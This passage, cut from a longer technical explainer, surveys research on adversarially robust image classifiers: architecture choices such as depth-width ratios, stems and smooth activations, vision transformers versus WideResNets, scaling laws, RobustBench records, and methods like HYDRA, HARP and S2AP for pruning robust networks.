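(1/(n − 1)) · (W₁/D₁ + W₂/D₂ + … + Wₙ₋₁/Dₙ₋₁),

where n is the number of stages, Dᵢ the number of blocks in stage i and Wᵢ its number of channels. The formula leaves out the last stage because of the 2021 finding. ResNet-50, a common network with about 26 million parameters, has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages and 64, 128 and 256 channels. Its ratio is the average of 21.3, 32 and 42.7, which is 32.

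Peng and colleagues then trained many networks of about this size with random depths and widths. Accuracy on clean images and under PGD tended to fall as the ratio of width to depth rose, although training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. The most robust tenth of the networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were much deeper and narrower than ResNet-50. The version they chose has four stages of 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, with 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels, which gives a ratio of 9. It has almost the same number of parameters as ResNet-50, and it raised accuracy under 10-step PGD at ε = 4/255 from 30.59% to 33.87%.

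### Stems and patches

The first layers of an image classifier, called the stem, shrink the image so that later layers have less to compute. ResNet-50's stem does this with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time, followed by a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Vision transformers usually cut the image into square patches that don't overlap. Researchers have also used this patch stem in some convolutional networks because it works well on clean images.

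Peng and colleagues tried several stems on ResNet-50, again with 10-step PGD at ε = 4/255 on ImageNet. "Postponed downsampling" leaves the second shrinking step to the first residual block:

| Stem | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50's own | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| 4 × 4 patches, no overlap | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 2 × 2 patches, no overlap | 56.38% | 31.91% |
| 4 × 4 patches, one every 3 pixels | 55.75% | 32.41% |
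| 4 × 4 patches, one every 2 pixels | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4 × 4 patches, one every pixel | 56.72% | 33.20% |
| Convolution with postponed downsampling | 57.08% | 33.08% |

Overlapping the patches improved robust accuracy more than shrinking them did. Going from 4 × 4 to 2 × 2 patches added only 0.23 points, while overlapping the 4 × 4 patches as much as possible added 1.5. Widening the original stem from 64 to 96 channels also added 1.5 points, with only about 10,000 extra parameters.

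### Squeeze-and-excitation and smooth activations

A squeeze-and-excitation block lets a network strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. It averages each channel into a single number, feeds these numbers through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting factor. The reduction ratio r sets the width of the small network's middle layer, which for 256 channels has 64 units at r = 4 and 16 at r = 16.

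The 2022 paper on residual networks found that adding these blocks in the simplest way made CIFAR-10 networks less robust. On ImageNet with r = 4, however, Peng and colleagues found that the blocks raised accuracy by about two points, both on clean images and under PGD. They suspected that the earlier paper's use of r = 16 explained the difference, so they trained WideResNets with six values of r. Smaller values gave better robustness, but accuracy fell below the plain network's only when r was above 32. Using r = 16 should therefore not have done any harm, so the choice of r only partly explains the disagreement.

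The activation function made the largest difference of any single change apart from the depths and widths. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The sigmoid linear unit (SiLU),

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs but bends smoothly in between. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-50 raised accuracy under PGD from 30.59% to 34.07%. GELU, a similar smooth function, gave 33.12%.

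Peng and colleagues repeat the usual explanation from earlier work, that smooth activation functions give better gradients. Adversarial training uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights, so smoothness should help with both. k-WTA had the opposite effect, because its discontinuities weakened the attacks used in training. Smooth activations also give the attacker better gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain.

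Some researchers have let the network learn the shape of its activation function. On CIFAR-10, these learned functions beat SiLU in WRN-28-10 but did worse than SiLU in ResNet-18. Peng and colleagues tried two learned versions of SiLU on ImageNet, which reached 33.76% and 32.22%, both below plain SiLU. They also tried using fewer activations, as transformers do, but accuracy under PGD fell to 24.84% with only one activation per block.

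### The combined design and its record

Peng and colleagues call a network that follows all these rules "Ra", for robust architecture. They applied the changes to ResNet-50 one after another and trained each version three times. Robust accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.31 points:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.05% | 30.59% |
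| + new depths and widths | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + wider convolutional stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

These networks used a form of adversarial training that needs little computation because it relies on single-step attacks. With full PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 34.96% to 44.14%, and clean accuracy rose from 63.87% to 70.17%. The redesigned network has 26 million parameters but is more robust than a standard WRN-101-2 with 127 million, which reached 42.00% under the same attack. Raising the weight in TRADES increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, whereas here both improved.

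The gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller, and they shrink as training improves. Peng and colleagues trained WRN-70-16 and their own version, RaWideResNet-70-16, in three ways. Two of these added artificial images from a diffusion model, which learns to produce pictures by removing noise step by step:

| Training data | WRN-70-16, AutoAttack | RaWideResNet-70-16, AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
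| + 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| + 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

The 71.07% accuracy was a record in 2023, but nearly all of the improvement came from the generated images and the accompanying training recipe, which raised the standard network's accuracy by 20 points. The new architecture added 0.38 points. The redesign helped smaller networks more, raising WRN-28-10 from 61.66% to 65.11% with a million generated images.

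A gain of 0.38 points is also too small to show that the larger network is more robust in general. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports results for both record networks under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, which neither network was trained on. Accuracy under this attack was 69.78% for the standard WRN-70-16 and 68.71% for RaWideResNet.

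### Vision transformers on small images

A vision transformer (ViT) turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention updates each patch's list with a weighted average of information from all the patches, using weights computed from their contents. A convolution combines only neighbouring pixels. This builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which helps when training data is scarce. A transformer has to learn such patterns from examples, so it usually needs more training data.

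Early vision transformers were less robust than WideResNets on CIFAR-10: the best network from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 57.58% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, when WideResNets had already passed 66%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues argued that the gap came from a lack of training data. They trained standard vision transformers with TRADES on the same 50 million generated images used to train the record-setting WideResNets.

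They tested this argument by varying the share of generated images in training. These runs used ViT-B/2, the smaller of their two networks, for 1,000 epochs. The attack was 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255, which tends to leave slightly higher accuracy than AutoAttack:

| Share of generated images | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
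| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training on generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy by 17 points. The network did almost as well with no real photographs in its training data, although the diffusion model that generated the images was trained on the CIFAR-10 training set.

The "/2" in the name means that each patch is 2 × 2 pixels, which gives 256 patches per CIFAR-10 image. The 16 × 16 patches that are common on ImageNet would give only four. Wu and colleagues did not test other patch sizes, so it is unclear how much the small patches contributed. Peng and colleagues' stem tests are little help, because in a transformer the patch size also determines how many patches self-attention compares.

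Small patches make the network slower than its size suggests. ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters, about a third of WRN-70-16's 267 million, but it needs more than half as much computation per image.

The main CIFAR-10 results, at ε = 8/255, separate the effects of architecture, size and training time fairly well:

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
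| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The best transformer is 4.3 points more robust than WRN-70-16. Switching to ViT-B/2 adds 0.6 points, moving to the larger ViT-L/2 adds another 0.9, and training five times as long adds the remaining 2.8.

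Even the 0.6-point difference may be slightly overstated, because Wu and colleagues chose a TRADES weight of 3 after comparing several settings by their accuracy on the test images. With the WideResNet recipe's weight of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1, ViT-B/2 reached 71.07%, the same as RaWideResNet. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, does not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues used a newer one, Lion, because the transformer trained badly with the usual method, but Lion raised the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by only 0.11 points.

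Transformers also seem to need long training. Huang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 for 500 epochs with 20 million generated images, and it reached 66.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. A WRN-28-10 with less than half as many parameters had reached 67.31% after 2,400 epochs with the same number of generated images.

On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16 have nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack, at 42.74% and 42.67%. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% after 6,000 epochs. Its lead over WRN-70-16 is much larger in clean accuracy, at 82.45% to 75.22%. ViT-B/2 was also more robust than WRN-70-16 in Huang and colleagues' ℓ2 comparison on CIFAR-10, keeping 72.00% accuracy.

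### How far scale goes without a new design

If data and training time matter this much, a standard WideResNet should also improve with more of both. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from generators of varying quality. Then they fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

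L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

For one of the better generators, the best number of parameters grew roughly as compute to the power 0.56, and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 3.6 times as large and trained on about 2.7 times as many images. By this standard, earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they had. When Bartoldson and colleagues used WRN-70-16's training compute on a network a third of its size, robust accuracy rose by about a point. The smaller network is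 probably the WRN-82-8 that RobustBench lists at 71.59%, above RaWideResNet.

Their largest network, WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% with 300 million generated images, three points more than WRN-70-16. The two networks differ in size but not in basic design.

WRN-94-16 is a better comparison for ViT-L/2 because, according to Wu and colleagues, it also trained for 10,000 epochs. Longer training therefore does not explain the transformer's 1.26-point lead. The transformer also had fewer parameters and trained on a sixth as many generated images, which were of slightly lower quality. This is probably the best evidence that the architecture itself helps on CIFAR-10, although nobody has trained the two networks on the same images with the same settings.

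The scaling formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, no matter how large the network and dataset are. In a small study, people scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool WRN-94-16. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the other 10% to images that the attack had changed so much that their original labels were no longer correct. If so, the standard budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and a model could get a perfect score only by agreeing with wrong labels.

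Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a WideResNet to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, roughly a billion times fewer. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and a different architecture might follow a different curve. But it suggests that scale alone won't be enough to reach human performance, and they call for better architectures and training algorithms.

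### Pre-training and ImageNet

Many practitioners take a network pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested how the choice of pre-trained network affects robustness when fine-tuning data is scarce. The study covered 40 networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, six datasets, two adversarial training losses and three fine-tuning procedures, or 1,440 combinations. Training used ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, and the tests added ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common image corruptions such as blur and noise.

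Convolutional networks pretrained on labelled images often did best, despite the growing popularity of transformers. This fits Wu and colleagues' results, in which the transformer also did badly until it had millions of extra images. Adversarially pretrained networks were the best choice when there was little compute for fine-tuning, but this advantage grew little with network size.

On ImageNet, the two types of network are close. Huang and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows several ideas from transformers. Both started from weights that the same method had pre-trained without labels, and both went through adversarial training at 4/255. In the last row of the table, training also pushed each network's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model:

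| Training | ConvNeXt-B, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ViT-B/16, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, ℓ2 2.0 | ViT-B/16, ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 49.40% | 51.62% | 40.01% | 53.26% |
| + 4 million generated images | 54.34% | 54.88% | 43.54% | 50.75% |
| + diffusion features | 56.42% | 55.53% | 47.64% | 55.81% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, which the networks had trained against, the transformer's lead shrinks from two points to half a point with more data, and in the last row the convolutional network is ahead. The transformer leads by 7 to 13 points under the ℓ2 attack, which neither network had trained against. Two networks with similar ℓ∞ scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle other attacks.

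The stem may be part of the reason. Singh, Croce and Hein found that replacing the patch stems of ConvNeXt and vision transformers with convolutional ones made the networks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks not used in training. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding about overlapping patches, though the two groups studied different families of networks.

### Current records

As of April 2026, the top of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 consists almost entirely of WideResNets. It ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced:

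| Network | Clean | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, raised the accuracy of WRN-94-16 under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA lowered this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the standard WRN-70-16 still ranks first with 42.66%.

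Neither list includes Wu and colleagues' transformers. Their published results of 74.97% and 44.07% would rank first on both if stronger attacks did not lower them.

### Automated architecture search

The rules above came from people comparing networks one choice at a time. A program can instead generate and test designs. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a network and keeps those that score better. The search started from NSGA-Net, an architecture from an earlier automated search, and evaluated 400 candidates in each of five runs.

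They wanted to find designs that are robust in themselves, so the candidates went through ordinary training, for at most 30 minutes each. A candidate's score was

17 / (16/C + 1/A),

where C is its clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that it still gets right under FGSM at ε = 8/255. Valentim and colleagues chose this single-step attack because a stronger one would have reduced almost every candidate to zero, which would have left the search nothing to select on.

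After longer ordinary training, the best design found by the search kept 47.88% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 39.73% for NSGA-Net. Under 20-step PGD, it kept only 0.13%, so its resistance to FGSM was weak evidence that it would resist stronger attacks.

Even after adversarial training, the network classified only 33.96% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack, while NSGA-Net managed about 40% with an eighth of the parameters. The abstract gives the larger network's overall accuracy under AutoAttack as 40%, but that figure counts only images it classified correctly before the attack. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed different training settings. It did better under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, classifying about 60% of all test images correctly, compared with 52% for NSGA-Net.

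### The cost in clean accuracy

Even the best robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. Besides the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, Bunzel measured this cost on three others. The third column below repeats the comparison with similar ordinary networks for each leaderboard, and the last column compares the ten most robust networks with the best ordinary classifier of any kind:

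| Leaderboard | Networks | Average loss against a similar network | Average loss of the top ten against the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 points | 5.85 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 points | 5.70 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 points | 21.21 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points | 13.06 points |

The third column is approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. For example, the figure for WRN-70-16 comes from an ordinary WRN-40-8 with 95.34% clean accuracy. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points. However, the matched WideResNets date from 2016 and were trained without generated images. An ordinary network trained on the same data as today's robust ones might score higher, which would make the measured loss larger.

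Newer designs lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists an ensemble that mixes an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WRN-70-16 to recover clean accuracy, reaching 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, a single network, has nearly the same clean accuracy (94.92%) and almost three points more robust accuracy. Their ViT-L/2 has 95.76% clean accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary WRN-40-8 but below the 99.50% of the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture has 82.45% clean accuracy, almost 14 points below the best ordinary classifier.

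## Pruning a trained robust network with HYDRA, HARP and S2AP

The most robust image classifiers have up to several hundred million weights, which makes them hard to store and run on small devices. Pruning shrinks a trained network by setting most of its weights to zero. Ordinary networks often lose little accuracy this way, but simple pruning rules destroy much of the robustness that adversarial training provides. HYDRA, HARP and S2AP choose which weights to keep by measuring the loss on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the best of these methods can remove 90% of a ResNet-18's weights with almost no drop in robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy drops by zero to thirteen points, depending on the method and the type of adversarial training.

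### Choosing a mask

A pruning mask m is a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. If the pruned network may keep k weights, the best mask solves

min over m with at most k ones of Σ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y),

where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask entry and the sum runs over the training images. The inner maximum is the same attack as in adversarial training, but the outer minimum searches over masks and leaves the weights θ alone. Trying every mask is hopeless. Six weights already allow 20 masks that keep three, and the VGG-16 network in the HYDRA experiments has 15.3 million weights. Gradient descent can't search the masks directly either, because a mask entry can't move gradually from 0 to 1.

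*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods for this problem. Fifteen first pretrain a dense robust network, usually by adversarial training, then choose the pruning mask, and finally fine-tune the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. Six look for a sparse network before the main training, and five prune during it. The finished network uses the same mask for every prediction, so it is deterministic, unlike defences that remove activations at random each time.

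Pruning methods can remove single weights or whole filters. Removing filters leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any computer. Removing single weights gives the method far more freedom to choose what to keep, but the zeros it scatters through the network do little to speed it up on ordinary hardware. In Piras and colleagues' tests at 90% sparsity, HARP left a ResNet-18 with 45.40% accuracy under AutoAttack when it removed single weights and 41.59% when it removed filters. With VGG-16, the figures were 42.83% and 35.62%.

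A pruning method must also set how much to remove from each layer. The simplest rule is to remove the same share from every layer, but layers differ greatly in size. VGG-16's first layer has 1,728 weights, and some of its later layers have over two million. At 99% sparsity, an equal share leaves 17 weights in the first layer and more than 23,000 in each of the large ones. At 99.9%, the first layer keeps only about two weights, and all the information the network receives about the image must pass through them.

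### HYDRA

The standard way to prune is to remove the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the robust loss decide instead. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pretrain the dense network with adversarial training.
2. Give every weight a score. The starting score is the weight divided by the largest weight in its layer, times √(6/n), where n is the number of inputs to each unit in that layer.
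3. For 20 passes through the data, keep only the weights with the largest scores in each layer, ignoring signs, and attack this pruned network with PGD. Then change the scores so that the loss on the attacked images falls. The weights themselves stay fixed.
4. Fix the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights for 100 more passes, starting from their pretrained values.

HYDRA removes the same share of every layer. Sehwag and colleagues added this rule to stop the algorithm from pruning mostly from the fully connected layers.

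Step 3 runs into a familiar problem. Selecting the top k scores is a step function, so a tiny change to a score usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. HYDRA gets round this much as BPDA does for an attacker. It makes the real selection on the forward pass, then treats the selection as having slope one on the backward pass. This straight-through gradient is

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ θᵢ · ∂L/∂(θᵢmᵢ),

where sᵢ is the size of the score. The product estimates how the loss would change if weight i were switched on. It is usually not zero for a weight that the mask has removed, so HYDRA can bring a weight back later.

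### An example with six weights

Suppose a linear classifier with six weights is correct when the sum of weight times input is positive, and it may keep three weights. All the weights are positive, so the worst an attacker with ε = 0.1 can do is lower every input by 0.1. Each weight then contributes θᵢ(xᵢ − 0.1) to the sum instead of θᵢxᵢ:

| | Weight | Input | Clean contribution | Attacked contribution | Starting score | Score after four steps |
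|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

With all six weights, the sum under attack is 0.11 and the classifier is still correct. Keeping only the three largest weights, A, B and C, gives the highest possible sum on the clean image (0.65), but the sum under attack is −0.10 and the classifier is wrong. Weight A causes the error because it multiplies a weak input by a large number, and the attacker's change to that input is larger than the input itself.

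The starting scores in the table are the weights divided by 4.0, leaving out the constant factor. If the loss is the negative of the attacked sum and the step size is 1, each update adds a weight's attacked contribution to its score. After four steps, B, F and D have the highest scores and give an attacked sum of 0.26. The best of the 20 masks, which keeps B, E and F, would give 0.27. The smallest weight, F, has risen from last to second because it multiplies a strong input that the attacker can barely weaken.

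Sehwag and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks. HYDRA removed some large weights and kept smaller ones instead, but still removed most of the weights closest to zero.

### How well HYDRA works

The main HYDRA experiment used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra training images. The dense network had 51.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at ε = 8/255. Pruning gave these results under the same attack:

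| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Learned scores with the best random start | 45.2% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Training a sparse network from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

The starting scores matter a great deal. When they are random, learning them does worse than removing the smallest weights at 90% and 95% sparsity. HYDRA's starting scores select the same weights as that rule, and training then improves the selection. The last row also supports training a large network first, since a network that is sparse from the beginning has much lower robust accuracy at 99% sparsity.

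AutoAttack lowered the dense network's accuracy to 48.3% and the 95% sparse network's to 44.8%. Both figures are a little under four points lower than under PGD, so HYDRA's pruning mask doesn't seem to cause extra gradient masking.

Whole filters are much harder to remove. VGG-16 had only 38.0% accuracy under PGD after HYDRA removed half of its filters, and 34.7% after the simple rule did.

### HARP and learned layer sparsity

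Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, kept HYDRA's scores but let the network learn how much to remove from each layer. Their method, HARP, gives every layer l a trainable number r, which sets the share of weights that the layer keeps:

share kept = a_min + (1 − a_min) / (1 + e⁻ʳ).

The lower limit a_min is a tenth of the share that the whole network should keep, which stops HARP from removing a layer entirely. The training loss is the robust loss plus a penalty for keeping too many weights:

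γ · max( (weights kept) / (weights allowed) − 1, 0 ).

For example, if a network of a million weights may keep 10,000 and currently keeps 100,000, the term after γ equals 9. It falls to 1 at 20,000 weights and to zero at 10,000. HARP starts with equal shares in every layer and a small γ, so that it first searches for a robust mask, then raises γ in steps until the network is small enough. It trains both the scores and the layer shares with the straight-through gradient, and makes as many passes through the data as HYDRA.

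Zhao and Wressnegger tested how much each part contributed by training only the shares or only the scores on a PGD-trained ResNet-18. At 99% sparsity, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 46.64% with only the shares, 43.69% with only the scores and 50.36% with both. At 99.9% sparsity, training only the scores gave higher accuracy than training only the shares (35.92% against 27.54%), and training both gave 39.39%. Scores probably matter more at 99.9% because each remaining weight has a larger effect on the network's output.

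Under AutoAttack, HARP's lead over two earlier methods grows with sparsity. Robust-ADMM, from 2019, trains the network so that the weights it needs least shrink, then removes the smallest. BCS-P prunes during training by sampling which connections to keep. These results are for the same PGD-trained ResNet-18, whose dense version has 45.30% robust accuracy:

| Method | Clean, 99% sparsity | AutoAttack, 99% sparsity | AutoAttack, 99.9% sparsity |
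|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | 71.42% | 37.64% | 18.80% |
| BCS-P | 71.84% | 40.55% | 12.03% |
| HYDRA | 75.53% | 40.89% | 23.97% |
| HARP | 80.13% | 45.58% | 34.32% |

HARP keeps all of the dense network's robust accuracy at 99% sparsity and loses less than three points of clean accuracy. At 99.9% sparsity, BCS-P left only two of the 1,728 weights in VGG-16's first layer, and the network's accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing.

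A rule that needs much less computation achieves most of HARP's improvement over HYDRA on CIFAR-10. LAMP, a 2021 method from ordinary pruning, scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large, then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. When Zhao and Wressnegger made HYDRA keep the same share of weights in each layer as LAMP, ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 99% sparsity rose from 45.84% to 50.07%, only 0.29 points below HARP.

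On ImageNet, LAMP's shares lowered HYDRA's accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.76% to 16.95% at 90% sparsity, while HARP reached 22.57%. HARP may do better because it keeps more weights in the early layers and the final one, so more information about the image gets in and out of the network. HARP was still about six points below the dense ResNet-50, which had 28.79% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and at 99% sparsity its robust accuracy fell to 11.24%.

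### S2AP and small shifts in the scores

Both HYDRA and HARP rank scores to create a mask, so a tiny difference near the cut-off decides whether a weight stays. In the six-weight example, the top three after three steps are B (0.80), F (0.41) and A (0.40), followed by C (0.375). Shifting the scores of A and C by less than 0.013 each is enough to swap them, and the swap raises the attacked sum from 0.02 to 0.22.

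Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, look for scores whose mask works well even after the worst small shift. They solve

min over s of max over z of L̂(θ ⊙ M(s + z, k)), with ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖s‖ in every layer,

where L̂ is the loss on adversarial examples, M builds the mask from the top k scores, and z is the shift. Here γ is the size limit, unrelated to HARP's penalty weight. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it is 0.001, so the shift in each layer can be at most a thousandth as long as the list of scores.

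S2AP perturbs pruning scores much as adversarial training perturbs pixels. After five ordinary passes through the data, it begins each update by attacking the images with PGD. It then shifts the scores by one gradient step to raise the loss, and shrinks the shift in any layer where it exceeds the limit. It updates the scores using the gradient at the shifted point, then removes the shift. S2AP works with any pruning method that learns scores. On ResNet-18, it lengthened pruning from 3.27 to 3.96 hours.

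Piras and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks with TRADES. Their dense ResNet-18 has 49.36% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives AutoAttack results after pruning, with the standard deviation they reported:

| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86 ± 0.16% | 50.10 ± 0.21% | 47.55 ± 0.81% | 48.30 ± 0.91% |
| 90% | 49.47 ± 0.24% | 50.34 ± 0.33% | 46.76 ± 1.34% | 47.27 ± 1.09% |
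| 95% | 48.29 ± 0.44% | 49.50 ± 0.46% | 42.95 ± 1.38% | 44.21 ± 0.92% |
| 99% | 42.24 ± 0.13% | 42.98 ± 0.39% | 36.10 ± 1.41% | 37.24 ± 1.20% |

S2AP improves HARP by 0.7 to 1.2 points, which is more than the results vary between runs. It improves HYDRA by about as much, but HYDRA's results vary by about a point between runs, so no single gain is convincing. Still, S2AP improved results in 23 of the 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, which covered three convolutional networks.

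Results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, are erratic. With WRN-28-4, S2AP raised HYDRA's robust accuracy from 31.24% to 42.43% at 99% sparsity but lowered it from 43.99% to 38.89% at 95%. Such large changes in both directions suggest unstable training, even though the reported standard deviations are only about one percentage point.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better masks, because S2AP fine-tunes the remaining weights with AWP, which trains against small weight changes and raises robust accuracy in dense networks too. Before fine-tuning, S2AP's masks for HARP on ResNet-18 were 0.7 points better at 80% sparsity, 0.2 better at 90%, 0.6 worse at 95% and 0.9 better at 99%. Each difference is smaller than the spread. Fine-tuning HARP's original masks with AWP would show how much the masks contribute, but Piras and colleagues did not report such a run.

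The masks made a much bigger difference for VGG-16. At 99% sparsity, S2AP raised HARP's robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.22% to 36.41%. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap, leaving 41.38% without S2AP and 42.04% with it.

### The adversarial pruning benchmark

Papers on pruning have often overstated robust accuracy because they used weak attacks. In Piras and colleagues' survey, only nine of the 26 methods had results under AutoAttack, although a few of the others predate it. Three papers ran PGD for fewer than ten steps. Zhao and Wressnegger found a worse mistake in the code for ANP-VS, a method that removes parts of a network during training. The code rescaled images so that pixel values could lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but clipped the attacked images to that range, which weakened the attack. When they reran the method, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 57.33% with this code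 and 31.10% with correctly scaled images.

Piras and colleagues therefore pruned the same networks with ten methods whose code they could run, and tested them all with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single weights removed. They leave out robust scratch tickets, which never train the weights at all. The dense column is empty for methods that do not start from a trained dense network:

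| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| Robust-ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| Robust Bird | – | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| TwinRep | – | 42.93% | 41.47% | 36.10% |
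| Li and colleagues (2020) | – | 41.31% | 39.29% | 31.37% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |

Flying Bird does best at 90% and 95% sparsity, and HARP does best at 99%. Flying Bird prunes during adversarial training, repeatedly removing the smallest weights and restoring an equal number of removed weights, chosen for having the largest gradients. It needs only one training run and no learned scores. Both methods let sparsity differ from layer to layer, which Piras and colleagues think explains why they do so well.

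They tested the idea with the simplest method available, which removes the smallest weights. At 90% sparsity, ResNet-18 had 39.69% robust accuracy when every layer lost the same share of its weights and 42.19% when LAMP set the shares. The LAMP result was better than that of MAD, which estimates how much each weight matters to robustness. At 99% sparsity, LAMP raised robust accuracy from 30.04% to 36.98%, above TwinRep, PwoA and MAD and less than two points below HYDRA. Few of the papers had compared their methods with anything this simple, so a better distribution of pruning across layers might also have given some of the gains credited to elaborate ways of ranking weights.

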